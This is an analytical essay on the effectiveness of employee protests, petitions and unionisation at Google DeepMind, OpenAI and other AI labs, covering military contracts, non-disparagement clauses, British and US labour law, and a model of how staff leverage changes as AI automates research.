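The outcome should also worry anyone who expects staff power to make AI companies more accountable, because staff can use that power for whatever they want. OpenAI's board was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's staff used their leverage to remove most of the board members who provided the kind of independent oversight that DeepMind's staff are asking for. Many of the staff at OpenAI thought the board had acted badly, and they may have been right.

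### Protests over Israel in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company cancel Project Nimbus. Police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and fired 28 people the next day, then more over the following week, bringing the total to about 50. The company said it had fired people for disrupting work, while the organizers said some had only been nearby.

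The sit-ins involved a few dozen people at a company of about 180,000, so they put little direct pressure on management. Google also had less freedom to concede than it had over Maven. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the Nimbus contract barred Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google would have had to break that contract to satisfy the protesters.

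A month later, DeepMind staff tried a quieter method. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reports that nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter dated 16 May urging Google to end its contracts with military organizations. They got only a short-lived assurance from Lila Ibrahim about weapons and surveillance, and Google kept the contracts.

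### The letters of 2026

The joint letter against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing, with nearly 1,000 signatures from Google and over 100 from OpenAI, came out in early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the deal protected the limits Anthropic had insisted on, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to promise those limits, but OpenAI already had good reason to do so, because the dispute had made them the standard by which the public would judge any such deal.

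Alex Turner, the DeepMind safety researcher who wrote *Why I left Google DeepMind*, was running a narrower campaign at the same time. He thought Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and strikes, and would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. But he thought a few people who were very hard to replace, or perhaps just one, might be enough. He chose Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

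Turner therefore addressed his petition to Dean instead of to management. It asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop a deal that crossed the red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. Many signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of people outside the United States, but the organizers left that out of the petition to improve their chances. Turner later regretted giving up part of the demand before any negotiation had begun.

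In March Dean and other researchers from rival labs signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Eighteen of the signatures came from DeepMind, and Turner had arranged eight of those. According to the New York Times, a former official said these signatures added to the Pentagon's worry that Google might sign a deal and then back out, as it had with Maven in 2018. Turner thinks he made the Pentagon more hesitant, and the Times report partly supports this. If he is right, a few signatures on a court brief may have slowed the deal more than a thousand on an open letter. But officials already distrusted Google because of Maven, and the company signed the deal less than six weeks after the Times article appeared.

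The April letter, signed by over 600 employees, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. News of the letter and the Pentagon deal came out within about a day of each other. Google had probably settled most of the terms by then, so the letter is a poor test of what 600 employees could achieve early in a negotiation. But timing can't fully explain the failure, because management had received similar objections two months earlier in the joint letter and the petition to Dean.

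The signers also agreed less than their number suggested. Turner didn't think Google should refuse all classified work, but he signed the April letter because he considered that better than no limit at all. Executives who knew about such differences could reasonably doubt that 600 people would take any further step together.

### Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori

Turner's campaign had begun in January over a different customer. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the Department of Homeland Security. He emailed Pichai, Demis Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud to ask them to end the sales, and got no reply.

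When the Pentagon deal became the more urgent issue, he wrote a 25-page proposal for terms Google could offer. It allowed missile defense, logistics and most intelligence analysis. It required human control over each use of force, and it barred the military from using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to AI staff would disclose that they had.

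Hassabis asked two senior policy employees to evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never gave him an assessment, and that members of their team told him to expect an answer in months. Google signed with the Pentagon before any answer came. The proposal was much more moderate than the April letter's request, and it came with contract language that a specialist in military law had reviewed, so extreme demands don't fully explain why the staff failed. But it would still have required Google to reject the Pentagon's central condition, that the Pentagon could use the models for anything lawful.

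Turner resigned and explained why in an essay, which *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) dates to 15 July. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the contract that Dean never made the threat. But this assumes that a threat would have worked, which is the point in question. Dean left in August with Google's backing for his new company, so Google never had to choose between him and the Pentagon.

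Sofia Liguori also tried to change DeepMind from inside before she left. In August 2025, just back from maternity leave, she wrote to her team asking how they could work on "AI for good" without discussing Project Nimbus. She told Breese that a senior manager turned down her request to raise the subject in a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels, and says the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. She officially resigned on 20 October 2026.

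Turner knew of only one other person who had resigned over the Pentagon deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that by October the BBC had spoken to several DeepMind workers who had recently resigned over military AI or were leaving. Two more DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, had resigned in September, but *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that they were concerned about the pace and dangers of AI development, so Google could not have kept everyone by giving up one contract.

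The resignations are not known to have changed any contract. They may even have reassured managers, who could see that hundreds of people had signed the April letter but only a handful had quit.

### The lifetime ban on criticizing Google

Liguori's departure had more effect on the non-disparagement clause that barred her from ever criticizing the company, though she had not set out to change it. She told Breese that she had been ready for Google to fire her, but that "being sued by Google is different". She broke the clause anyway by giving interviews.

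Her former colleagues then checked their own contracts, and many found the same clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the company to the surveillance state in George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November, and most other accounts are based on its article.

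Those accounts differ on what Google conceded. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* says that Google has begun removing "the NDA" from new contracts, which would be a far larger change than the one Google confirmed. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) protects a company's secrets, while a non-disparagement clause restricts criticism even when it reveals nothing secret. If Google removed only the non-disparagement clause, an engineer could criticize the Pentagon deal, but an NDA might still prevent them from publishing its terms.

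Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) gives a more careful summary. Google removed only the part of the clause that continued after employment ended, and only from contracts for new hires. A spokesperson said the company had done this "recently". Separately, an executive told employees that Google does not apply the restriction to people who have left. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) agrees that existing contracts stayed as they were. The position differs for three groups:

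| Group | Lifetime ban in the contract? | What Google did or said |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | No | Removed the ban on criticism after employment, on an unpublished date before 3 November 2026 |
| People who have left | Yes, if they signed the old contract | An executive told staff, by 3 November, that Google does not apply the ban to them |
| Current staff on old contracts | Yes | Had not amended their contracts by early November |

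New hires apparently still can't disparage Google while they work there. Current staff on old contracts can't either, and once they leave they must rely on the executive's statement. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) reports that they want Google to amend their contracts too. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, Google was considering a retroactive amendment, which would turn the statement into a contractual right. That would protect them better than a promise about enforcement, which a later executive could withdraw.

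Liguori's disclosure clearly made the clause an issue among her colleagues, and Google then had to explain itself to them. Tech Policy Press, which published Breese's article, goes further and credits her with helping to "force a U-turn". That is too strong for the new contracts, because Google may have changed them before she spoke. The statement about former staff may also describe an existing practice, as Radar Digital's wording suggests, though Breese reports it as a new commitment. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), Liguori said that "even just a single person speaking out" makes a difference. She was probably right about the clause, but the military contracts she had resigned over did not change.

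OpenAI went further in a similar dispute. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company then wrote to most former staff releasing them from the agreement. Google could easily do the same.

### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Demand | Tactic and numbers | Result | Other explanations |
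|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and renounce warfare technology | Petition with about 4,000 signatures; about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract expire and ruled out AI for weapons | Small contract; bad publicity; doubts among leaders |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | Over 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave | Altman returned and most of the directors left | Microsoft and other investors wanted the same |
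| Google sit-ins, April 2024 | Cancel Project Nimbus | Sit-ins by a few dozen people | Google fired about 50 people and kept the contract | Few participants; contract barred withdrawal |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | End military contracts | Nearly 200 signatures | Verbal assurance; contracts continued | Google Cloud, not DeepMind, held the contracts |
| Joint letter, early 2026 | No mass surveillance or killing without oversight | Nearly 1,000 signatures at Google, over 100 at OpenAI | Both companies signed Pentagon deals | Pentagon pressure; rivals ready to sign |
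| Petition to Dean, early 2026 | Stop any deal that crossed the red lines | About 250 signatures | Dean backed Anthropic in court; Google signed | Dean may never have threatened to leave |
| April 2026 letter | Refuse classified work | Over 600 signatures | Google signed | Letter came very late |
| Resignations, 2026 | End or restrict military work | A handful of people | No known change to contracts | Google could cover their work |
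| Non-disparagement clause, 2026 | Remove the lifetime ban | One public breach; dozens in an internal discussion | New contracts changed; assurance for leavers | Change may have come before the protest |

The share of staff who took part only partly explains which protests succeeded. About 5% of Alphabet's workforce signed the Maven petition and about 5% of DeepMind's signed the May 2024 letter, but only the Maven petition succeeded. The dispute over the non-disparagement clause involved far fewer people than the April 2026 letter and achieved more. Numbers probably mattered most at OpenAI, where little of the company would have remained if the signers had left.

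A credible offer of jobs elsewhere also helped OpenAI's staff. Turner argues in a footnote that Google could easily have broken up a large group of senior staff, because Pichai could have offered some of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest would have lost confidence in one another. OpenAI's staff avoided this problem because nearly everyone had signed and Microsoft would take them all. Google's protesters had no such offer. A researcher who left over the Pentagon deal could go to Anthropic, but Anthropic had not offered to hire 600 people at once.

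Signing a pledge or letter and then staying at the company can weaken later threats. DeepMind as an organization, Hassabis and Dean all signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, and none of them left or publicly renounced the pledge when Google accepted the Pentagon's terms. Turner thinks this teaches companies and governments that such people will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line. Employees who sign a letter every year and keep working have the same effect, to a lesser degree.

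Differences in how much companies stood to lose by conceding fit the results best. Google gave up a contract worth a few million dollars in 2018, and in 2026 it gave up a clause it said it wasn't using against departing staff. It refused to break a contract with Israel or to risk the treatment that Anthropic had received from the Pentagon. This roughly matches the bargaining model, in which a weak threat can win only a small concession. OpenAI's directors made a large concession, but they faced by far the strongest threat.

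Managers' own wishes are harder to separate from the cost of losing a contract, because a leader who dislikes military work will mind losing a military contract less than one who believes that democracies need Google's help. Google's leaders moved toward that belief between 2018 and 2025, so the Maven petition might have failed in 2026 even if the contract had still been worth only $9 million.

On this evidence, the DeepMind campaign is more likely to win a narrow right to refuse military projects than to end the Pentagon deal. The Pentagon has also made itself less vulnerable to any one company's refusal. It announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026), and a senior official said it would "never again" rely on a single AI provider.

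### Two earlier studies of AI workers' activism

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed six years of campaigning by AI researchers and engineers in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and to their bargaining power from a shortage of AI talent. He thought future activism would depend on both and considered its prospects uncertain.

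A shortage of top researchers may be necessary for staff to have leverage, but it wasn't enough in 2026. Labs were paying far more for these researchers than in 2020, yet staff achieved less on military contracts than they had in 2018.

Shared culture may have weakened instead. DeepMind has grown quickly, so many of its staff joined after the Maven protest, and the newest joined after Google had dropped its pledge on weapons. People who strongly objected to military work had less reason to apply. Turner's experience suggests another possibility: the beliefs survived, but few people would act on them. In February 2026 he asked the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body meeting in Paris, to support Anthropic publicly. Its leaders told the conference that they planned to poll members on a statement. According to Turner, they never held the poll and told him that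 the group could not act before Anthropic's deadline. He warns that readers can't verify his accounts of private conversations, but the leaders announced the planned poll publicly.

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan ask why workers should have any say over the harm that AI causes. They describe a process in which someone identifies a harm, someone with authority decides whether it matters, and the organization responds. Workers claim a place in that process because the systems affect them, because they made the product, or because they know from close experience how it works.

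Secrecy has weakened employees' claim to speak from close experience. Maven's critics knew that the project analyzed drone footage. In 2026 most engineers had no such knowledge of Gemini's classified work, and Turner points out that the government would not call Google to report that it had used the model in a bombing. Staff could still say that they had made the product, but they had to object to what the contract allowed rather than to harm they had seen. Managers find such objections easier to dismiss as speculation. Under a lifetime ban on criticism, even someone who knows of a harm may be afraid to report it outside the company.

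Most of the 2026 protests failed at the decision stage. Staff identified the risks clearly and early, and Turner proposed detailed terms, but nobody with authority had to respond. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's account helps explain why DeepMind's staff turned from letters to a union and an ethics body, both of which would give them a formal role in the decision.

### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

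People remember the Maven and OpenAI protests because the staff won, but protests that failed in the same years are less famous. In February 2019, Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract worth up to $479 million to supply augmented-reality headsets to the US Army. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected democracies. His refusal suggests that the Maven victory was unusual even then, so comparing only Maven with the Pentagon deal could exaggerate how much power staff have lost since 2018.

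Many failures never reach the news. Turner mentions that before he began his campaign, Google had ignored a large petition about its work for immigration agencies. Liguori asked for a team meeting and was refused, which the public knows only because she later resigned and gave interviews.

Successes that involved no public protest are missing too. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry was among the successful submissions. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. No public protest preceded the withdrawal. Managers may sometimes drop a project because they expect their staff to object, and to outsiders these cases would look like ordinary business decisions.

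The cases also influenced one another. After Maven, Google's executives prepared for later protests, and the Pentagon remembered Maven too. Staff who fail with one method try another, so they keep using petitions on the demands that management is least willing to grant, which may make petitions look weaker than they are. In all of these cases, staff had no recognized union, so they couldn't call an official strike or hold Google to a collective agreement.

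## What staff can legally bargain and strike over

If DeepMind's unions win recognition, Google will have to negotiate with them, which petitions and open letters have never made it do. But the law can force Google to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, while the campaign is mainly about military customers and conscience. British strike law covers more subjects, so staff may be able to strike lawfully over issues Google has no duty to negotiate.

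### How compulsory recognition works in Britain

The rules are in the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, which Parliament most recently amended through the Employment Rights Act 2025. The Central Arbitration Committee explains them in *Statutory Recognition*, a guide for applications it receives from 30 October 2026. The unions applied on 12 November, so the guide covers the DeepMind case.

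To request recognition, a union writes to the employer and identifies the workers it wants to represent. The employer has 10 working days to answer. If it refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend. Google's reply in May started that second period, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted. Without an extension, it would have ended on 17 June, so the unions gave the talks nearly five months more than the law required.

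The CWU called the talks historic, but the unions could hardly have refused them. A union that rejects an employer's prompt offer of help from Acas, or ignores it for 10 working days, can't apply to the committee.

After the unions apply, the committee appoints a panel of three, including one member who has represented employers and one who has represented workers. Google has five working days to respond and to list everyone in the proposed bargaining unit. The panel then checks, among other things, that at least 10% of the unit already belong to the unions and that no union already bargains for anyone in it. Bot Mutiny reports that the unions asked the committee to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, which refers to this 10% test. In a unit of 1,200, 10% is 120 members. About 300 London staff were trying to join in 2025, so the unions should pass easily.

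The panel must also reject a union's application if it accepted one from the same union for substantially the same unit within the past three years. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by Unite and the CWU against Google UK Limited. That application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when Google told Fortune (2026) that neither DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognized union. If the committee had accepted it for substantially the same unit, it would have to reject the new one. Two large unions would presumably have checked this before applying.

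If the two sides can't agree within 20 working days on who belongs in the bargaining unit, the panel decides. It gives priority to whether the unit is compatible with effective management. It also considers both sides' views, the workers' jobs and locations, and the risk of splitting a workforce into small groups.

The CWU's technology branch has been through this stage with the UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. According to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026), the staff's formal employer wanted to exclude managers, lawyers and human resources staff from the bargaining unit because of possible conflicts of interest. The union submitted its application on 6 August and expected a decision on the unit by 20 November.

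Google could cause more trouble by arguing for a much larger unit. Stan reports that it has more than 7,000 UK staff, and 10% of them would be more than 700 people. If the panel chose that unit and the unions had too few members in it, the application would fail, and they couldn't apply again for their original unit for three years. Google isn't known to have proposed this.

If most workers in the bargaining unit are union members, the committee normally declares the union recognized without a vote. At DeepMind that would take 601 members. The committee can still order a ballot if it thinks one would help industrial relations, or if it has credible evidence that many union members don't want the union to bargain for them.

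An independent body runs a secret ballot at the workplace, by post or both. Only people who were in the unit on the day the committee received the application can vote, so Google can't change the result by hiring. If every stage took its standard time, with no extensions from the panel, the DeepMind ballot would close in late February 2027, or earlier if the parties agreed on the unit.

Disputes can greatly delay the recognition process. The CWU applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the ballot closed ten months later. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) reports 17 votes for recognition and 71 against, with all 88 eligible workers voting. Under the rules of the time, the panel could accept the application only if it thought a majority would probably favor recognition. Either the evidence of support was misleading or many people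 changed their minds. Shop workers differ from AI researchers, but DeepMind's organizers could also misjudge their colleagues' support.

A losing union can't apply again for the same unit for three years, and the employer can't try to end a winning union's recognition for the same period.

If the unions win, the two sides have 30 working days to agree on how they will negotiate, then another 20 with the committee's help. If they still disagree, the committee imposes a procedure that the courts can enforce. Google would have to follow it but could reject every proposal the unions made.

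### The thresholds that applied to DeepMind

Two of the main thresholds changed on 6 April 2026, according to the government's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The unions sent Google their request in May, so the new rules apply to the whole DeepMind case.

| | Before 6 April 2026 | When the DeepMind unions applied |
|---|---|---|
| Union membership needed to apply | 10% of the unit | 10% of the unit |
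| Evidence that a majority would probably favor recognition | Required | Not required |
| Votes needed to win a ballot | A majority of votes cast, and at least 40% of the unit | A majority of votes cast |

The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the 2025 Act also lets ministers lower the membership threshold to as little as 2%. Ministers had not lowered it when the unions applied.

In a unit of 1,200, the old 40% rule required at least 480 yes votes, however few people voted against. These invented results show the difference:

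| Yes | No | Turnout | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 37.5% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 310 | 300 | 51% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 470 | 250 | 60% | Union loses | Union wins |
| 490 | 470 | 80% | Union wins | Union wins |
| 470 | 490 | 80% | Union loses | Union loses |

The old rule mattered most when turnout was low. With 600 voters, a union needed 80% of them to vote yes. With 960 or more, the rule made no difference, because any majority was above 480. DeepMind's organizers hope that just over half the unit will vote. At that turnout, the old rule would have required almost four yes votes for every no.

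Opponents used to be able to help defeat a union by not voting, but now they have to vote against it. The drawback for the unions is that they could win narrowly on a low turnout. If they won by 310 votes to 300, Google would have to negotiate with them, but its managers would know that about three-quarters of the unit had not voted for recognition.

### Union access and the Prospect agreement

Since 30 October 2026, unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to meet and recruit staff. Thompsons Solicitors' *Trade union rights* explains that access can be physical or digital. The Central Arbitration Committee (2026) enforces the right, and Stan reports that employers who keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000.

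Prospect announced its agreement with Google three days later. The agreement lets the union contact UK employees in person and online, and hold sessions on union membership at the company's offices. In *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026), a Google spokesperson said the company had acted "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" while preserving "direct dialogue" with staff. Prospect had made a similar agreement with Meta, covering about 5,000 people, in September. Google's agreement is therefore better evidence of the law's effect on companies than of a change in Google's attitude to unions.

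Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition itself, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. That could complicate the DeepMind claim. The committee can't accept an application if another union already has a recognition agreement covering even one worker in the unit. An access agreement doesn't count, but a recognition agreement between Google and Prospect covering some of the same staff could have blocked the CWU and Unite if it had been made before the panel accepted their application.

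The CWU and Unite don't need Prospect's agreement to reach DeepMind staff. Once the panel accepts their application, they have five working days to request access to the unit. They can also pay an independent person to send their material to employees' homes.

From the same point, neither side may use threats, bribes or undue influence to affect the outcome. Google couldn't, for example, offer staff money on condition that the union lost. In the Apple case the panel looked for evidence that the company's conduct had changed how people meant to vote, and found none. Under the current guide, a union no longer has to show that votes were affected in this way. If an employer ignores an order to put things right, the committee can declare the union recognized without a ballot.

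### The limit to pay, hours and holidays

In a 12 November email to DeepMind's UK staff, organizers asked for a union, collective bargaining and "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". A ballot victory would give the union a legal right to bargain, but not over how Google develops or deploys AI.

The *Employment Relations Act 1999* defines collective bargaining under the compulsory procedure as negotiations about "pay, hours and holidays". According to Steinhorn, DeepMind argues that contracts and technologies fall outside bargaining, an argument that appears to be based on this definition.

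DeepMind is probably right that the committee can't make it negotiate over the Pentagon deal. But if DeepMind means that the law prevents such negotiations, it is wrong. The same part of the Act lets the two sides agree to bargain over other matters, before or after the committee declares a union recognized, so Google would be choosing to exclude military contracts from bargaining.

If the unions won recognition, Google would also have to consult them about collective redundancies and, if they asked, about health and safety, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). A recognized union can also request information it needs for bargaining, and the committee can order the employer to disclose it. The unions probably couldn't use this power to obtain the text of the Pentagon deal, because they could hardly argue that they needed it to negotiate terms such as holidays. The duty to consult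 on redundancies could matter more if Google began replacing researchers with AI.

### Ways to negotiate about ethics anyway

The simplest way for staff to gain bargaining rights is for Google to agree to them. Brightmine's *Information and consultation at work* describes the scope of voluntary recognition as "entirely a matter for negotiation". Google has refused once, but it could still agree at any stage, even after losing a ballot.

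Google would have to negotiate with the unions over pay, so they could offer to accept a smaller raise in exchange for a right to refuse military work. If average pay in the unit were $500,000, an invented figure, each 1% raise for 1,200 people would cost Google $6 million a year. Members would have to want the right more than the money, and those who don't object to military work might resent giving up pay for it.

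British law presumes that a collective agreement does not bind the employer and union unless it is in writing and states that it does. However, employees can enforce any terms that become part of their individual contracts. A promise that nobody will lose pay or face discipline for declining weapons work could fit into those contracts fairly easily. A promise to set up an independent ethics board fits less well, so the unions would need Google to agree explicitly that it was binding.

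Such a conscience clause still isn't about pay, hours or holidays, so Google could refuse to discuss it. The unions could present part of it as a pay issue by asking that engineers keep their salaries and bonuses when they decline a project. Google would probably answer that the clause is really about who does which work. Calling the clause a working condition helps the unions much more if they strike than it does in bargaining.

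The union can seek publicity without Google's agreement. The committee usually holds its hearings in public and publishes its decisions. Union officials have not signed DeepMind's employment contracts, so they can criticize the company without breaking its non-disparagement clause. Employees have some protection too, because a British employer can't use a contract to stop a worker from making a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, which covers matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health. But an engineer who reveals a lawful contract because she thinks it immoral may well not be protected.

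### Which strikes the law protects

Strikers in Britain normally break their employment contracts, and a union that calls a strike encourages the breach. The 1992 Act protects the union from being sued if it acts over a "trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice. The union doesn't have to be recognized, so the CWU and Unite could ballot their DeepMind members without waiting for the committee.

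A trade dispute is a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects, including terms and conditions of employment, the allocation of work, and discipline. The list covers much more than pay, hours and holidays, but it doesn't include an employer's choice of customers.

In 1977 the Court of Appeal considered a case very similar to DeepMind's. Broadcasting staff who opposed apartheid had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa. The court ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, said it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term releasing its members from broadcasts to South Africa and the BBC had refused.

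Later law makes his suggestion a less reliable guide for DeepMind's unions. In 1982 Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute, which had previously covered disputes merely "connected with" the listed subjects. In a House of Lords case that year, Lord Cross said that a union couldn't turn a dispute with no real connection to working conditions into a trade dispute just by demanding a new contract term.

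Two cases about teachers are more encouraging for staff. In 1993 the Court of Appeal allowed a union to boycott national curriculum tests because the dispute was mainly about workload, although many teachers also objected to the tests on educational grounds. In 2003 the House of Lords held that teachers who refused to teach a disruptive pupil were in a dispute over their terms and conditions, because the dispute concerned what their employer could tell them to do.

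A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon deal would therefore probably be unprotected, but one for the right to decline military projects would have a fair chance of protection because it would concern engineers' own duties. Google's lawyers could argue that this demand was a pretext, citing the union's own statements, including its May demand for an end to US and Israeli military use. If the unions want the option of a lawful strike, they have good reason to make the right to refuse their main demand.

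Staff would also have to follow the strike ballot procedure, in which only union members can vote. Before the latest reforms, at least half the members entitled to vote had to take part, and a majority of those voting had to vote yes, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Industrial relations changes herald start of sweeping reforms*. The 2025 Act provides for ending the turnout rule. Where that rule applies, a union with 300 members at DeepMind would need at least 150 of them to vote, and 76 yes votes could be enough.

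Since 18 February 2026, a union has had to give 10 days' notice of action, down from 14, and a successful ballot authorises action for 12 months, according to the TUC, the federation of British unions. One advantage for a research strike is that the unions could hold the ballot early and wait to strike until just before an important Gemini training run. Strikers are also protected from unfair dismissal however long the action lasts, according to the government's *Trade union requirements*. The previous limit was 12 weeks, and a research strike might need longer than that to do damage.

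A secret research strike, in which staff quietly held back their best ideas, would not be protected because Google would have received no notice. Google could dismiss those staff for failing to do their jobs. If the union announced the action, Google could refuse to pay people who did only part of their work, so they might lose nearly as much pay as they would by walking out.

London staff at OpenAI or Anthropic could not lawfully strike in support of DeepMind staff. British law bans industrial action against an employer that isn't a party to the dispute, so each group would need a trade dispute with its own company.

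### How US law differs

Most of DeepMind's staff work outside Britain. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to form unions and bargain.

US law would suit DeepMind's campaigners better on one point. An American employer must bargain with a union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which usually include work assignments and discipline. A US union could therefore probably make Google negotiate over a conscience clause, which British unions can't do through compulsory recognition.

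An AI lab would probably still have no duty to bargain over military contracts themselves. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered a cleaning company that had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the staff who worked there. The court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on its workers, but not over the decision to drop the customer. A decision to take on a customer seems at least as unlikely to require bargaining. A union can propose terms on such decisions, but it can't insist on them as a condition of signing an agreement.

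US law also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to assign work, discipline staff or act similarly on the employer's behalf. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape company policy. In 1980 it held that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and how. Senior AI researchers who direct teams or set research priorities might lose their rights in the same way, and they are the people a lab would find hardest to replace. Giving researchers real power over which systems a company builds could strengthen the company's argument that they are managers. British law has no such automatic exclusion, so the Wikimedia union could ask to include managers in its unit.

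A research strike would be riskier in California than in London. US law protects employees who stop work completely, although the employer can permanently replace those striking over pay or conditions. It generally doesn't protect people who stay at work and refuse part of the job, so Google could fire them. Employees also have a right to act together without a union, but mainly in their own interests as workers. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this law, denied that protection to nursing home staff who had complained about conditions for residents. Engineers who protest on behalf of civilians in Gaza could be denied protection for the same reason.

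The remedy for illegally firing an organizer illustrates the weak penalties that Andrias criticizes. The company usually has to reinstate the worker with back pay, minus whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. An AI engineer who found an equally good job within weeks would be owed almost nothing, so the law would do little to deter a lab from firing her.

Andrias also objects that US law requires a company to bargain only with its own employees. Engineers, contractors, data annotators and cloud workers at many firms help to build an AI system, and an agreement at one firm does not bind the others. Compulsory recognition in Britain has the same weakness. She contrasts the US system with industry-wide bargaining, which is common in much of Western Europe.

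### The Alphabet Workers Union

Some Google employees in the United States launched the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021 without waiting for recognition. They did so with the Communications Workers of America, which is separate from Britain's CWU. The Alphabet union admits contractors as well as direct employees, and DeepMind's US staff can join.

Google does not recognize the union as its workers' representative and has no duty to bargain with it. The union relies on publicity and petitions, such as the one it delivered in July on layoffs. It can speak for its members without winning a majority anywhere, but it can't sign a contract for nonmembers.

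The Alphabet Workers Union has won votes among small groups of contractors. In April 2023, a team in Austin, Texas, that worked on YouTube Music voted 41 to 0 to join. Their direct employer was the outsourcing company Cognizant, but the labor board decided that Google controlled their conditions enough to count as an employer too, and ordered it to bargain. Google refused and challenged the decision in court. In February 2024, Cognizant's contract for the work ended and the team lost their jobs without ever having negotiated with Google.

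## How long the leverage can last as AI automates research

Garrison Lovely wrote that AI workers' power was near its peak, but he didn't say when the peak would come. The bargaining model can make his claim precise enough to compare with evidence on how much AI research still depends on people.

### When leverage peaks

In the model, leverage rises and falls with s × V, where s is the share of a lab's research that still needs its staff and V is the value of that research. Automation lowers s, but it can also raise V, because a lab progressing faster loses more when work stops. Leverage grows as long as the rise in V outweighs the fall in s, and it peaks when that stops being true. If V doubles in a year, for example, leverage falls only if s drops by more than half.

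In this invented example, V doubles every year while AI takes over more of the work:

| Year | Value of research (V) | Share needing staff (s) | Leverage (s × V) | Leverage divided by the cost of a demand that also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the first year, staff leverage rises by more than half even though staff lose tasks to AI. In the second year, it falls by more than 40%. The growth of V matters as much as the fall in s. If V grew by only 20% a year, leverage would fall from 0.9 to 0.84 in the first year and to 0.29 in the second.

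The last column covers demands that get more expensive as AI gets more valuable. If the Pentagon's spending on AI grows as fast as V, the cost to Google of giving up the Pentagon deal doubles each year, and the staff's leverage over it falls from the start. A demand with a fixed cost, such as removing a non-disparagement clause, gets easier to win until s × V peaks. The staff's leverage over military contracts could therefore already be falling while their leverage over smaller matters is still growing.

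### How much research AI agents complete

OpenAI has published some of the most direct evidence on s. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

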